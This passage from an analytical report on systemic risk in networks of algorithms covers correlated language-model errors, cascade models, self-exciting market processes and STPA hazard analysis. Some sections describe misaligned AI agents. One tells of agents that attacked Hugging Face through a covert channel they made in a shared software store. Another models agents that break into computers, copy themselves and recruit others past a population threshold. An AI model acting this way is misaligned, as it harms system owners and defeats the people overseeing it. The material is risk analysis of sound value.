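Reconstructions can also make a network look safer than it is. A 2018 working paper listed on the European Central Bank's page for Fabio Caccioli compares several reconstruction methods on loans from Japanese banks to firms. In most instances, the real network carried more systemic risk than any of the reconstructions. A supervisor who relies on one reconstruction may therefore underestimate the risk because of the method used.

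Collecting data on the links directly is better, but authorities often start only after a crisis. Mexico's central bank began gathering daily data on exposures between banks after the peso crisis of 1994, and in 2009 the G20 countries launched an effort to fill gaps in their data. An ECB working paper from May 2026 builds networks for euro-area countries from records of who owes what to whom.

It's unclear how far these methods would carry over to algorithms. They work because every loan enters one bank's total lending and another's total borrowing. For AI agents that call one another's services, counts of messages sent and received might serve as the totals. Links through a price leave no such totals, since a program can read a price repeatedly without reacting to it. An analyst would have to infer those links from behaviour, as Eisen did.

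### What outsiders can see of AI agents

The AI Agent Index is the nearest thing to a public register of AI agents. Academic researchers compile it largely from what developers publish, and the 2025 edition covers 30 prominent agents. The researchers found that most developers disclosed little about safety testing. Agents had no agreed way of identifying themselves to websites, and some imitated human visitors. Most of the agents ran on models from three families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so a flaw in one family could cause many agents to fail together.

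The index lists products, though, not deployments. One entry may represent millions of running copies, each with its own instructions and principal. The index describes what an agent can do, but not which other programs it interacts with.

Identifiers would help with that. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed attaching an identifier to an agent's interactions, so that the other party can tell that an agent is involved and which one. If platforms logged these identifiers, investigators would have something like the Chicago exchange's log of the Flash Crash. To help find shared causes, an identifier would also need to be traceable to the underlying model and its version. A dishonest operator could still leave the identifier off, and identifiers would not reveal connections between electricity companies that affect one another only through the grid.

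The setting in which agents meet determines who could require identifiers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, distinguishes three settings. A single organisation that governs all the agents can list them. Several organisations that share a platform can make disclosure a condition of joining. On the open internet, no central authority can impose requirements on everyone. The report includes agent identity standards among the infrastructure that is still missing.

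Even a complete list of intended links can miss actual ones. A map based on OpenAI's design would have shown no links between the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they made their own channel out of a shared software store. A map therefore needs to include anything that several agents can read and write, even if no one expects them to use it for messages.

### Failures with a shared cause

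Common-cause failures can hit programs that have no link to one another. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for its Falcon software, which runs with deep access to customers' Windows computers. The update made the software read past the end of a list in memory, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft, and technicians had to repair many by hand.

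A faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed computers at American airlines and British doctors' surgeries on the same morning, although neither had passed the fault to the other. A list of each organisation's suppliers would have given warning of this shared risk, but a map of who communicates with whom would not. Microsoft estimated that the update affected less than 1% of all Windows machines, so the share of machines affected was a poor guide to the disruption. A second data centre would have been no use as a backup if both centres ran Falcon. CrowdStrike afterwards promised to release such updates in stages, so that if the first recipients' machines crashed, the update would not reach the rest.

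Engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how much a shared cause weakens a backup. Let p be the probability that one component fails, and let β be the fraction of its failures that strike all the components at once. The remaining failures are independent. The probability that all n components fail together is then approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Three programs each check the same transaction, and each misses an error 1% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. But if a fraction β of each program's misses are shared by all three, and β is 10%, shared misses have a probability of 0.001 and independent ones add only about 0.0000007. All three then miss the error about once in a thousand times, which is a thousand times more often than a designer who assumed independence would expect. Halving β would roughly halve this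 risk, while adding a fourth checker of the same kind would barely change it.

The answer depends almost entirely on β, which is hard to measure because joint failures are rare. The American nuclear industry estimates such fractions from a database of past events, which Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021) describe in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*. Two analysts review each event to decide whether the failures shared a cause, a risk specialist checks the results for consistency, and outside experts make a final review. Analysts can still read the same event report in different ways, and Ma and colleagues say engineering judgement remains part of the process.

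The industry also has to discard old data. Its 2003 estimates used events from 1985 onwards, but since 2009 they have used only events from 1997 onwards, because shared failures were much more frequent in the earlier years. A value of β for language models would probably go out of date much faster than one for pumps and valves.

The beta-factor model also cannot represent partial failures, since it assumes that a shared cause disables either one component or all of them. The nuclear analysts use the more detailed alpha-factor model, which estimates separately how often two, three or more components fail together. These separate estimates matter for a system that follows the majority vote of three checkers, because two faulty checkers are enough to defeat it.

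### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

A firm that wants independent checkers might use models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models make different mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When 71 models answered one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

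These figures give the chance that two models agree when both have failed. They are not values of β, which concerns how often the models fail together. They still show that a second model's agreement is weak evidence for the first one's answer. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and used different architectures, so the problem may persist as models improve.

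Kim and colleagues simulated how this could affect job applicants. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With twenty firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of that gap is legitimate, because good rankings would also agree about unsuitable applicants.

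*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures joint failure more clearly. Nine models from seven families judged how the sentences in a pair relate to each other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average judge erred on about 32% of items, so roughly 16% of its errors were shared by the whole panel. This share is roughly equivalent to β and is higher than the 10% in the example of the three checkers.

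Kohli also converts the average correlation between two judges' errors, r, into a number of independent votes. For k judges, the formula is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges can't raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Many of the items were deliberately chosen as ones people disagree on, so some of the "errors" were defensible minority readings. Still, differences in item difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

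An average over pairs can hide the worst case, in which every component fails at once. Suppose three checkers, A, B and C, each examine four transactions. All three are correct on the first, A and B are wrong on the second, A and C on the third, and B and C on the fourth. Each checker errs twice and each pair errs together once, but the three never fail together. Now suppose all three are wrong on the first transaction, and A, B and C are each wrong alone on one of the others. Each checker still errs twice and each pair still errs together once, but all three fail together on one transaction in four.

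Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind in practice. All 67 models in the study missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would miss about 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would look like an error shared by every model. Chen had already replaced an automatic grader because it misread some models' answers.

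Pairwise correlations are more useful for predicting how a committee performs on average. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) estimated these correlations from half the questions in four tests and used them to predict committees' losses on the other half. Their predictions accounted for 97% of the variation in losses, compared with 84% for predictions that assumed independent errors.

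A committee of models can do badly even when its members almost never all fail together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that were wrong tended to agree with one another and outvote those that were right.

Buying models from several suppliers seems to help only a little. Chen measured an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families on a mixed set of questions. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between models of the same family and others in a test of numerical estimates. A different kind of check, such as a fixed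 payment limit, is more likely to catch errors that all the models miss.

All these measurements come from tasks with an answer key or a set of human judgements. An agent that sets prices or negotiates a contract has neither, so its operator may not know for weeks that a decision was wrong. Estimating β for such agents would require a reviewed record of joint failures, like the nuclear industry's, with the model version in every entry.

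## Mathematical models of instability and cascades

A map of connections shows where a failure could travel, but predicting whether it would also requires a rule for how each component responds to its neighbours. A mathematical model combines the map with the rule, and often produces a critical threshold, a value of some condition at which the behaviour of the whole system changes abruptly. For the booksellers, the threshold was the point where the product of their two multipliers passes 1. Models of larger networks use much the same calculation. Roughly, a disturbance dies out if it causes less than one further disturbance of its own size, and grows if it causes more.

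### May's stability condition

In 1972 many ecologists believed that an ecosystem with more species, and more links between them, would be steadier. The ecologist Robert May tested the idea on a system with no design at all, in a two-page paper called *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?*

Take n components at rest. If something disturbs one of them and the others stay put, it returns to its resting level at a rate of 1. This is called self-damping, and it sets the unit of time. Each component affects any other with probability C. The strength of each effect is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, so some effects push up and others pull down. When n is large, the system almost certainly settles after a small disturbance if

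σ√(nC) < 1

and almost certainly does not if the left side is above 1.

With 100 components and C = 0.1, nC is 10 and its square root is 3.16, so the system is stable only if σ is below 0.316. If σ is 0.25, σ√(nC) is 0.79 and the system settles. If engineers then double the number of links, so that C is 0.2, σ√(nC) rises to 1.12 and the system becomes unstable, although no component has changed and no link is stronger than before.

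The limit on σ depends on nC, the number of components that affect each one, rather than on size alone. A million programs have the same limit as a hundred if each program is affected by ten others. Adding programs is dangerous when each new one affects all the others, as it does when they all read and move the same price.

The square root appears because random pushes partly cancel, which doesn't happen when programs imitate one another. If every link pushes in the same direction with average strength m, the condition becomes roughly nCm < 1. With ten links per program, the limit on m is 0.1, about a third of the limit on σ.

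The pattern of pushes matters too. Two programs that push each other in the same direction can make a disturbance grow, as the booksellers did. If one pushes up and the other pulls down, the disturbance dies away however strong the effects are, as long as neither program responds late. Food webs contain many such links, because predators benefit from their prey and harm them. May's condition therefore can't predict whether a particular forest will collapse, but it removed a reason for confidence by showing that complexity alone does not bring stability. A direct test would need the strength of every interaction, which ecologists rarely have. For pricing or trading programs, rival firms would have to disclose this information.

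May also held the interaction strengths fixed, but programs that learn will change them. Crutchfield (2009), in *The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems*, points out that agents who anticipate one another start chasing each other's changing strategies, so the group oscillates where simpler agents would not. He argues that most emergent properties, including fragility, can't be predicted. May did predict fragility, but for a system whose parts never adapt.

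### Threshold cascades

May's condition covers small disturbances and doesn't show how many components fail once the system loses its equilibrium. Duncan Watts's *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (2002) addresses that question. Each component in the model has two states, which here can be "working" and "failed". It fails when the share of its neighbours that have failed reaches its threshold.

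Suppose each purchasing program in a supply network stops ordering once at least 20% of the programs it deals with have stopped. A program that deals with five or fewer others stops after one of them fails, while a program that deals with six stops after two fail. Watts calls the first group "vulnerable", as *Local cascades induced global contagion* explains. A component with k links is vulnerable if its threshold is at most 1/k. One failure can spread widely only if vulnerable components form a connected cluster that extends through the network.

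For a random network with an average of z links per program, the arithmetic is short. Each link that carries the failure to a new program leads, on average, to

z × (the chance that a program has at most three links)

further links that carry it onward. The limit is three because a vulnerable program has at most five links, and the failure uses one to enter and one to leave. With an average of four links, the chance is 43% and the result is 1.73, so a single failure can set off a large cascade. With an average of eight, the chance is 4% and the result is 0.34, so the failure fizzles out.

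The result is above 1 only when z lies between about 1.02 and 5.76. *Threshold Cascade Dynamics in Coevolving Networks* describes the two limits in general terms. Below the lower limit, the network is too fragmented for anything to travel far, and above the upper limit, it is so dense that few components reach their threshold.

Extra links therefore make this network safer, but they made May's less stable, because the two models use different response rules. In May's model the effects of neighbours add up, so each new neighbour adds another source of disturbance, whereas Watts's components respond to a proportion, so a new neighbour reduces the influence of the others. A map of the links is not enough to tell which model a given network resembles.

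The dense network is safe against a single failure, but not against a shared fault that stops a fifth of the programs at once. Watts found that large cascades are rare just below the upper limit, but those that occur reach almost the whole network. A long record of small, harmless failures is therefore weak evidence that a network just below that limit is safe.

Variety does not always make a network more stable. According to *Heuristic Strategies for Persuader Selection in Contagions on Complex Networks*, Watts found that networks were more stable when their nodes had varying numbers of links, but less stable when the nodes had varying thresholds.

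Real cascades are more complicated than the threshold model. *Local cascades induced global contagion* applies threshold rules to the adoption of an online service, and attributes the service's spread to outside influences and people with no interest in adopting, as well as to varied thresholds. Researchers also have to infer people's thresholds from their behaviour. A simple program's threshold is written in its code, in a rule such as "stop if a fifth of suppliers stop", but an AI agent may not have a fixed threshold.

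### Links that absorb small shocks and spread large ones

Bank failures spread by a different rule, because a failed bank passes on a loss of a particular size. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and Robert May argued in *Systemic Risk in Banking Ecosystems* (2011) that links between banks absorb shocks in some conditions and spread them in others. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi worked out when links switch from absorbing shocks to spreading them.

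A small example reproduces their main result. Ten firms can each absorb a loss of 10. An eleventh firm goes bankrupt and leaves debts unpaid. Any firm that fails as a result passes on whatever loss it couldn't absorb.

| Who bears the loss | Failures after a loss of 55 | Failures after a loss of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| The ten firms in a chain, one after another | 5 | 10 |
| All ten firms equally | 0 | 10 |
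| Five firms equally, with no links to the other five | 5 | 5 |

When the loss is 55, sharing it among all ten firms costs each 5.5, and none fail. When the loss is 150, each firm's share is 15 and all ten fail, whereas half survive in the split network. Sharing losses among all the firms is therefore best for small shocks but among the worst arrangements for large ones. Which network does better depends on how large the loss is relative to the firms' combined cushions, which total 100 here.

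This applies only to unpaid debts. In 2008 much of the damage spread in other ways, as lenders refused to renew short-term loans and banks sold similar assets into falling markets. A regulator who checked only the table would have missed both. The same reasoning could apply to programs that share a load, such as servers that take over one another's customers, if someone knows how much spare capacity each one has.

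### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2010) models two networks that depend on each other in this way.

The model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes and random links inside each. Each node in A is paired with one node in B, and each depends on the other. An accident destroys some nodes in A, and their partners in B fail too. A node keeps working only if it belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network and its partner belongs to the largest cluster in the other. Nodes cut off in A bring down their partners in B, which cuts off more nodes in B, whose partners in A then fail, and so on until no more nodes fail.

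Let k be the average number of links per node and p the share of nodes that survive the accident itself. A single random network keeps a large working cluster as long as p is above 1/k. For the coupled pair, p has to be above 2.4554/k. (The preprint's abstract gives 2.445, apparently a slip.) With four links per node:

| | Single network | Coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest survivable p | 0.25 | 0.614 |
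| Share of nodes the accident can destroy | 75% | 38.6% |
| Share working when p = 0.62 | 55% | 37% |
| Share working when p = 0.61 | 54% | none |

One more percentage point of damage barely touches the single network but finishes the coupled pair. The reason is visible in the equations for S, the share of all nodes that still work at the end. For a single network,

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

The bracket is the chance that a node has at least one link into the working cluster. In the coupled pair, a node and its partner both need such a link, so the bracket is squared:

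S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

Suppose the working cluster had shrunk to 5% of nodes, with p at 0.62 and k at 4. In a single network, 11% of nodes would have survived the accident and have a link into that cluster, so a cluster of 5% is smaller than the network can support. In the coupled pair, only 2% would qualify, so the cluster would shrink further. The smallest cluster that can sustain itself in the coupled pair is 1.2564/k, or 31% of nodes, and below that the only solution is zero. A single network has no such minimum, so its cluster shrinks smoothly to zero. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks (2020)*, a review, describes the same contrast between continuous and abrupt collapse.

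The collapse can appear to be stopping. With p at 0.61, the share of nodes still working falls from 61% to 54%, 45%, 41% and 39% in successive stages. The losses keep shrinking for a while, then grow again until no working nodes are left.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, the few very well-connected nodes in some networks, stop protecting against random damage when two networks depend on each other. A single network with hubs withstands such damage better than one with the same average number of links spread more evenly. In a coupled pair, a hub in one network may depend on a node with only one or two links in the other, which makes networks with hubs more fragile than evenly linked ones.

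The evidence for these results comes from simulations, which agree closely with the formulas. The simulated networks obey the same assumptions as the formulas, so the agreement confirms the mathematics but is not evidence of how real power stations behave. The jump is also sharp only in infinitely large networks. In a network with N nodes, the threshold becomes a range whose width is proportional to 1/√N.

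### What the shape of a network leaves out

The main objection to such models is that failures in a power grid need not spread from neighbour to neighbour. When a power line fails, its current shifts at once to every other available path, according to the laws of circuits, and may overload a line far away. Paul Hines, Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez and Seth Blumsack tested how much this matters in *Do Topological Models Provide Good Information About Electricity Infrastructure Vulnerability?* (2010). They simulated random failures and deliberate attacks on 40 areas of the eastern American grid. For each, they computed two measures based only on the network's shape and used a model that included power flow to estimate the size of the blackout.

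The measures showed some similar trends on average but were only mildly correlated in individual simulations, and the kind of attack that looked worst depended on the measure. Hines and his colleagues concluded that judging a grid by its shape alone can be misleading. Their blackout sizes also came from a model, so the study shows that adding the physics changes the results but doesn't establish that the new results are correct.

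For example, suppose three parallel power lines each carry 60 megawatts and one fails, so the other two have to carry 90 each. With the same network map, the two remaining lines keep working if each can carry 100 megawatts, but both fail and the power goes out if each can carry only 80.

The usual reply is that a network model needs the physics or rules of its domain as well as the network's shape. This seems right, and Watts's and May's opposite conclusions about extra links support it. For trading programs, the domain rules would include how the exchange matches orders and when it pauses trading; for shops, they would include the pricing formulas. But a model built on one market's rules is of little use for understanding another, and many of the rules are private. Abstract models remain useful for showing that a kind of collapse is possible and which quantities to measure, but they are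 a poor basis for ranking which nodes to protect.

### Events that trigger further events

Another family of models needs no map at all, only a list of times at which something happened. Seismologists use them for earthquakes, which set off aftershocks, which set off more. In a self-exciting model, also called a Hawkes process, events arrive at a background rate, and each one temporarily raises the rate of further events. The key number is the branching ratio, n, the average number of events that one event triggers directly. (It has nothing to do with May's n.)

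If n is below 1, each outside event leads on average to a family of

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

events, counting itself, as *Packets, Transactions and Queues (2026)* sets out for market data. A ratio of 0.3 gives families of 1.4 events, 0.75 gives 4, and 0.95 gives 20. With a constant background rate, n is also the share of all events that earlier events triggered. At n = 1 the average family becomes infinite.

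Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, used this ratio to measure how far a market drives itself. They counted each change in the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell the E-mini, the contract at the centre of the Flash Crash, as an event. There were over 24 million such changes in regular trading hours between 1998 and August 2010. They fitted the model in windows of 10 to 30 minutes, assuming that each event's influence fades exponentially.

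The ratio was around 0.3 until mid-2000, reached 0.6 in 2002 and settled between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. Filimonov and Sornette concluded that over 70% of price changes were by then reactions to earlier ones, and linked the rise to the growth of algorithmic trading. To check that the rise didn't merely reflect busier markets, they assigned each day's events random times and fitted the model again, and the high ratios disappeared.

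They also compared two days on which American share prices fell sharply. On 27 April 2010, when a rating agency downgraded Greece's debt, the ratio stayed in its normal range. On 6 May, with a similar fall and similar volume, it rose from an average of 72% to 95% at the worst moment, and it had left its normal range about 15 minutes before that.

*Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013), a study from the investment firm Capital Fund Management, disputed the long-term rise. It used data on the same contract from 1998 to 2011 and fitted its model to two months at a time. In this model the influence of an event fades much more slowly, so a small part of it lasts for days. The ratio was close to 1 throughout, but the shortest delay between an event and its reactions fell steadily, at close to the pace at which computer chips improved.

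To explain the disagreement, they generated artificial data with a ratio of exactly 1 and reactions that got faster over time, then analysed it with Filimonov and Sornette's method. The method gave a ratio below 1 that rose year after year, much like the published one. This happened because many reactions in 1998 came too late to fall inside the 30-minute window, and more fell inside it by 2010.

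Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, responded with their own artificial data, which mixed busy and quiet periods in which no event triggered any other, so the true ratio was 0. Fitting a model with a constant background rate gave a ratio near 1, because the fit treated the busy periods as chain reactions. They also listed biases from outliers and from the slow-fading memory itself. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, also argued against a ratio of 1, attributing such estimates to trends, shocks and shifts that analysts had handled badly.

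Each side has shown that the other's method can produce the other's result from data in which that result is false, but this doesn't establish which error occurred in the real market. In *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, the fit ended at the boundary of 1 in only one of 3,512 windows of data from the Chicago exchange, which seems to be evidence against the market being permanently critical. But a fit with a short memory would miss the slow reactions that Hardiman and colleagues rely on.

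A market that always sits at the threshold would also need an explanation, which Hardiman and colleagues admit they lack. According to *Endogenous Liquidity Crises* (2019), if this kind of instability causes sudden crises, either markets stay very close to the threshold or their parameters occasionally drift across it. The paper treats the second option with caution because letting parameters vary can hide that a model is wrong. Wehrli and Sornette (2022), in *The excess volatility puzzle explained by financial noise amplification from endogenous feedbacks*, report that markets inherently tend to evolve towards instability.

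Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, examines a ratio that drifts over time. While the ratio is above 1, activity grows exponentially but stays finite. He simulated a process whose ratio jumped from 0.65 to 1.35 for eight "memory times", each roughly as long as an event's influence lasts. By his formula for the average rate, activity would rise about thirtyfold before the episode ended. A conventional fit, which assumes one constant ratio below 1, gave a median estimate of 0.96, although the true average over time was 0.79. Brief runaway episodes can therefore make a market look as if its ratio is always close to 1. This is a possible but unproven explanation of the high estimates, because the result comes from simulated data and Sornette is a party to the dispute.

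Both camps agree that reactions within half an hour have become more common. Hardiman and colleagues say so, and describe bursts of trading in 1998 as no less inevitable but slower. This matters for the risk from algorithms because a person now has less time to step in, even if the total amount of self-excitation never changed.

Without account-level records, nobody can use either the ratio or Neil Johnson's count of very fast price moves to tell a chain reaction from a thousand programs that each respond to the same news report.

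### A population threshold for AI agents

The models above all take the number of components as given. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) examines what happens when the components can increase their own number. The paper, which appeared in October 2026 after the attack on Hugging Face, concerns misaligned agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such agents might break into computers and start more agents there, steal access to a commercial model, or recruit agents that are already running.

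Suppose first that each agent works alone. In each round it succeeds with probability q, and each success adds κ new agents on average. A fraction μ of existing agents also disappears each round, because they run out of computing budget or someone shuts them down. The population grows if κq is above μ, so the critical success rate is μ/κ. This rate doesn't depend on the number of agents, because additions and losses are both proportional to that number.

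Now suppose that all N agents work on one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N) and then adds κN agents. The critical success rate is still μ/κ, but a larger group is more likely to reach it. Ecologists know this pattern as the strong Allee effect, in which a species that depends on cooperation dies out below a certain number and thrives above it. Crawley and Tanaka treat hacking as a search through branching possibilities and derive

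p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

where p₀ is the success rate of a group of tested size N₀, and β measures how much extra agents help. Doubling the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical population:

N_crit = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents, which succeed 10% of the time. The critical success rate is 20% and β is 0.035, so the threshold is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. The laboratory would see its group shrink, while a group of 500 identical agents would be expected to grow.

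Because β is an exponent, the threshold is very sensitive to the model's inputs. Crawley and Tanaka estimated β from OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Their estimates ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents were allowed. In the example, those values give thresholds from about 1,780 agents down to 88. The same sensitivity can help defenders. Raising the rate of losses by a quarter would raise the critical success rate from 20% to 25% and the threshold from 463 agents to about 2,900.

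The model rests on several assumptions that its authors spell out. The supply of computers to break into never runs short. A large population is no easier to detect than a small one. A successful joint attempt brings in new agents in proportion to the existing number, and useful work also rises in proportion to it. Crawley and Tanaka varied the last of these:

- If agents duplicate some of one another's work, the threshold in the example rises to about 1,714.
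- If a shared bottleneck caps the useful work, it is about 550, but with β at or below roughly 0.026 every population declines.
- If crowding makes large groups less effective, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow.

The equations also track the expected population, which can differ from the typical outcome when each round either succeeds or fails completely. Suppose a failed round loses 10% of the group's agents, and a successful round adds 50% but loses the same number. The critical success rate is then 20%, as in the example. At that rate, however, the group shrinks over a typical run of rounds, because a few runs with unusually many successes raise the average. For the group to grow in a typical run, the success rate has to be about 24%, which requires about 1,900 agents instead of 463 if the example's other numbers stay the same.

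Nobody has tested the model against reality yet. Each estimate of β rests on three group sizes, and many other curves would fit three points but diverge widely at larger sizes. Setting up a new agent also takes more than exploiting a known flaw. Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory and state that it doesn't establish whether current populations of agents are near a threshold. To find out, they propose that developers gradually enlarge test populations in controlled conditions and measure the success rate at each size. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents.

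## Finding hazards with the methods of safety engineering

Most cascade models need numbers that nobody has for a system still being designed. Engineers who design aircraft and chemical plants have the same problem, and they use hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could do harm. It relies on diagrams and expert judgement and needs few measurements. The older methods start from broken parts, so they are poor at finding emergent failures.

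### Why a search for broken parts falls short

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the components in a table, write down how each could fail, and work forward to the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they work backward from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it.

Chiodo and Müller imagine electricity companies that all switch on their customers' devices at 2 a.m., and their example shows what such a search leaves out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies each control 200,000 car chargers, that each charger draws 7 kilowatts, and that power stations can follow a change in demand of up to 2 gigawatts in five minutes. One company's command adds 1.4 gigawatts and is harmless, but five at once add 7 gigawatts, which is more than the power stations can follow.

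An FMEA table for this system would list a charger that sticks in the "on" position and a server that sends no command, but not a charger that starts when told to, because that is normal operation.

An engineer who already suspected the danger could add "all five companies choose the same hour" to a fault tree, but might then dismiss it as too unlikely after the usual calculation. If each company picked one of six night hours independently and at random, the probability that all five would agree is 6 × (1/6)⁵, or about 1 in 1,300. In practice they would all use much the same forecast of demand, so they would almost certainly agree. The forecast is a shared input, as in a common-cause failure, although no component has failed.

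In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) set both methods aside for similar reasons when they studied how an AI developer might lose control of agents inside its own company. They add that fault trees assume an identifiable trigger, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They also ruled out numerical risk models because a catastrophic loss of control has never happened, so there is no historical rate to use.

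### STPA, step by step

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on the premise that accidents come from inadequate control, which can have causes other than a broken part. She and John Thomas set out the method's four steps in the *STPA Handbook* (2018).

Analysts begin with the losses that the people concerned would find unacceptable. For the chargers, these might be injuries or deaths in a blackout, damaged equipment, and customers who can't drive to work. The analysts then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough:

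- Demand changes faster than the power stations can follow.
- Nobody can reduce demand in an emergency.
- Cars are still uncharged in the morning.

The last hazard keeps the analysis honest. Without it, the safest design would be one that never charges a car.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what information comes back. Here the grid operator commands the power stations and publishes a demand forecast. Each company commands its own chargers and receives their meter readings. The companies don't tell the operator their plans, and the operator can't give them orders. The diagram makes it fairly easy to see the weakness, which is that five controllers act on the same grid, none receives information about the others' commands, and nobody controls the total.

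The diagram also shows each controller's process model, Leveson's term for what the controller treats as true about the system. The process model in every company's program includes the operator's information that demand is lowest at 2 a.m. That information was correct when the operator published it, but it becomes wrong because five companies rely on it.

In the third step, analysts take each command in turn and go through four ways in which it could be unsafe. For one company's "switch on" command, the results might look like this:

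| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the system needs it | Cars are uncharged in the morning |
| Somebody gives it when it is dangerous | The company starts all its chargers while the other four do the same |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Chargers start before the operator has brought extra power stations into service |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | Charging continues into the morning peak |

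The second row is the one missing from the FMEA table. Going through the same four rows for "switch off" reveals another danger. When the price rises at 6 a.m., all five companies stop charging, and demand falls by 7 gigawatts at once.

Finally, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could come about or why a safe one might not work. Here are four for the chargers:

- The forecast leaves out the devices that the companies are about to switch on.
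- Meter readings arrive every half hour, so the surge is over before any company can see it.
- The companies send an "off" command, but it never arrives. Chiodo and Müller point out that a blackout can also take down the communication networks needed to turn the appliances off.
- After a bad night, every company's program moves to the next cheapest hour, and they all choose 3 a.m.

Only the third involves equipment that has stopped working, and there the surge itself stopped it.

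### The constraints that come out

Analysts obtain safety constraints by turning the hazards round. Some state what must always hold, and others what must happen if it doesn't. The analysis of the chargers yields at least these:

1. All the companies together change demand by no more than 2 gigawatts in any five minutes.
2. Each company sends its switching plan to the grid operator and keeps within the limit it gets back.
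3. If the grid's frequency falls, which happens when demand exceeds supply, chargers stop without waiting for a command.
4. Every car is charged by the time its owner has set.

The first constraint causes only a short delay. Each of the five companies may add 0.4 gigawatts every five minutes, so it starts its chargers in four batches over fifteen minutes. But somebody has to track the number of companies, because if a sixth joined with the same allowance, the total added in five minutes could reach 2.4 gigawatts.

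Constraints need analysing too. If every charger stopped at the same frequency, the third constraint would cause the sudden drop it is supposed to prevent. Germany had this problem with solar panels. Its grid rules required them to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 hertz, which was sensible when there were few of them. Once there were many, a modest disturbance could have removed many gigawatts of supply in a moment, even though every panel complied with the rule. A 2012 ordinance required older installations to be refitted so that they would not all disconnect together.

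### How much more does STPA find?

The *STPA Handbook*, by Leveson and Thomas, claims that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found and many more, often ones that involved software or no failure. It also reports that in some comparisons the analysts did not know that an accident had already happened, and only STPA found its cause.

STPA did less well when Sulaman and colleagues (2019) compared it with FMEA on a car's forward collision avoidance system. The two methods delivered similar results. This was only one system, and it suited FMEA because a single manufacturer specifies how the sensors, software and brakes work together. A competent engineer filling in the FMEA table for the brake controller will think about the data it receives from the sensor. The table helps much less when the other component belongs to a company the engineer has never heard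 of.

Counting scenarios is a hard way to settle which method is better. A longer list may contain more real dangers or just more descriptions of the same one, and the count depends heavily on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. Testing whether each method finds an accident hidden from the analysts gives better evidence, because there is a right answer. The claim that STPA always finds everything the other methods do seems too strong, but STPA has a specific advantage for networks of algorithms because it requires analysts to consider a correct command given at the wrong moment.

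Researchers have begun to apply STPA to the most capable AI systems. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) worked from a published safety argument for controlling an AI agent and found that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. He recommends it as a complement to existing checks on AI models.

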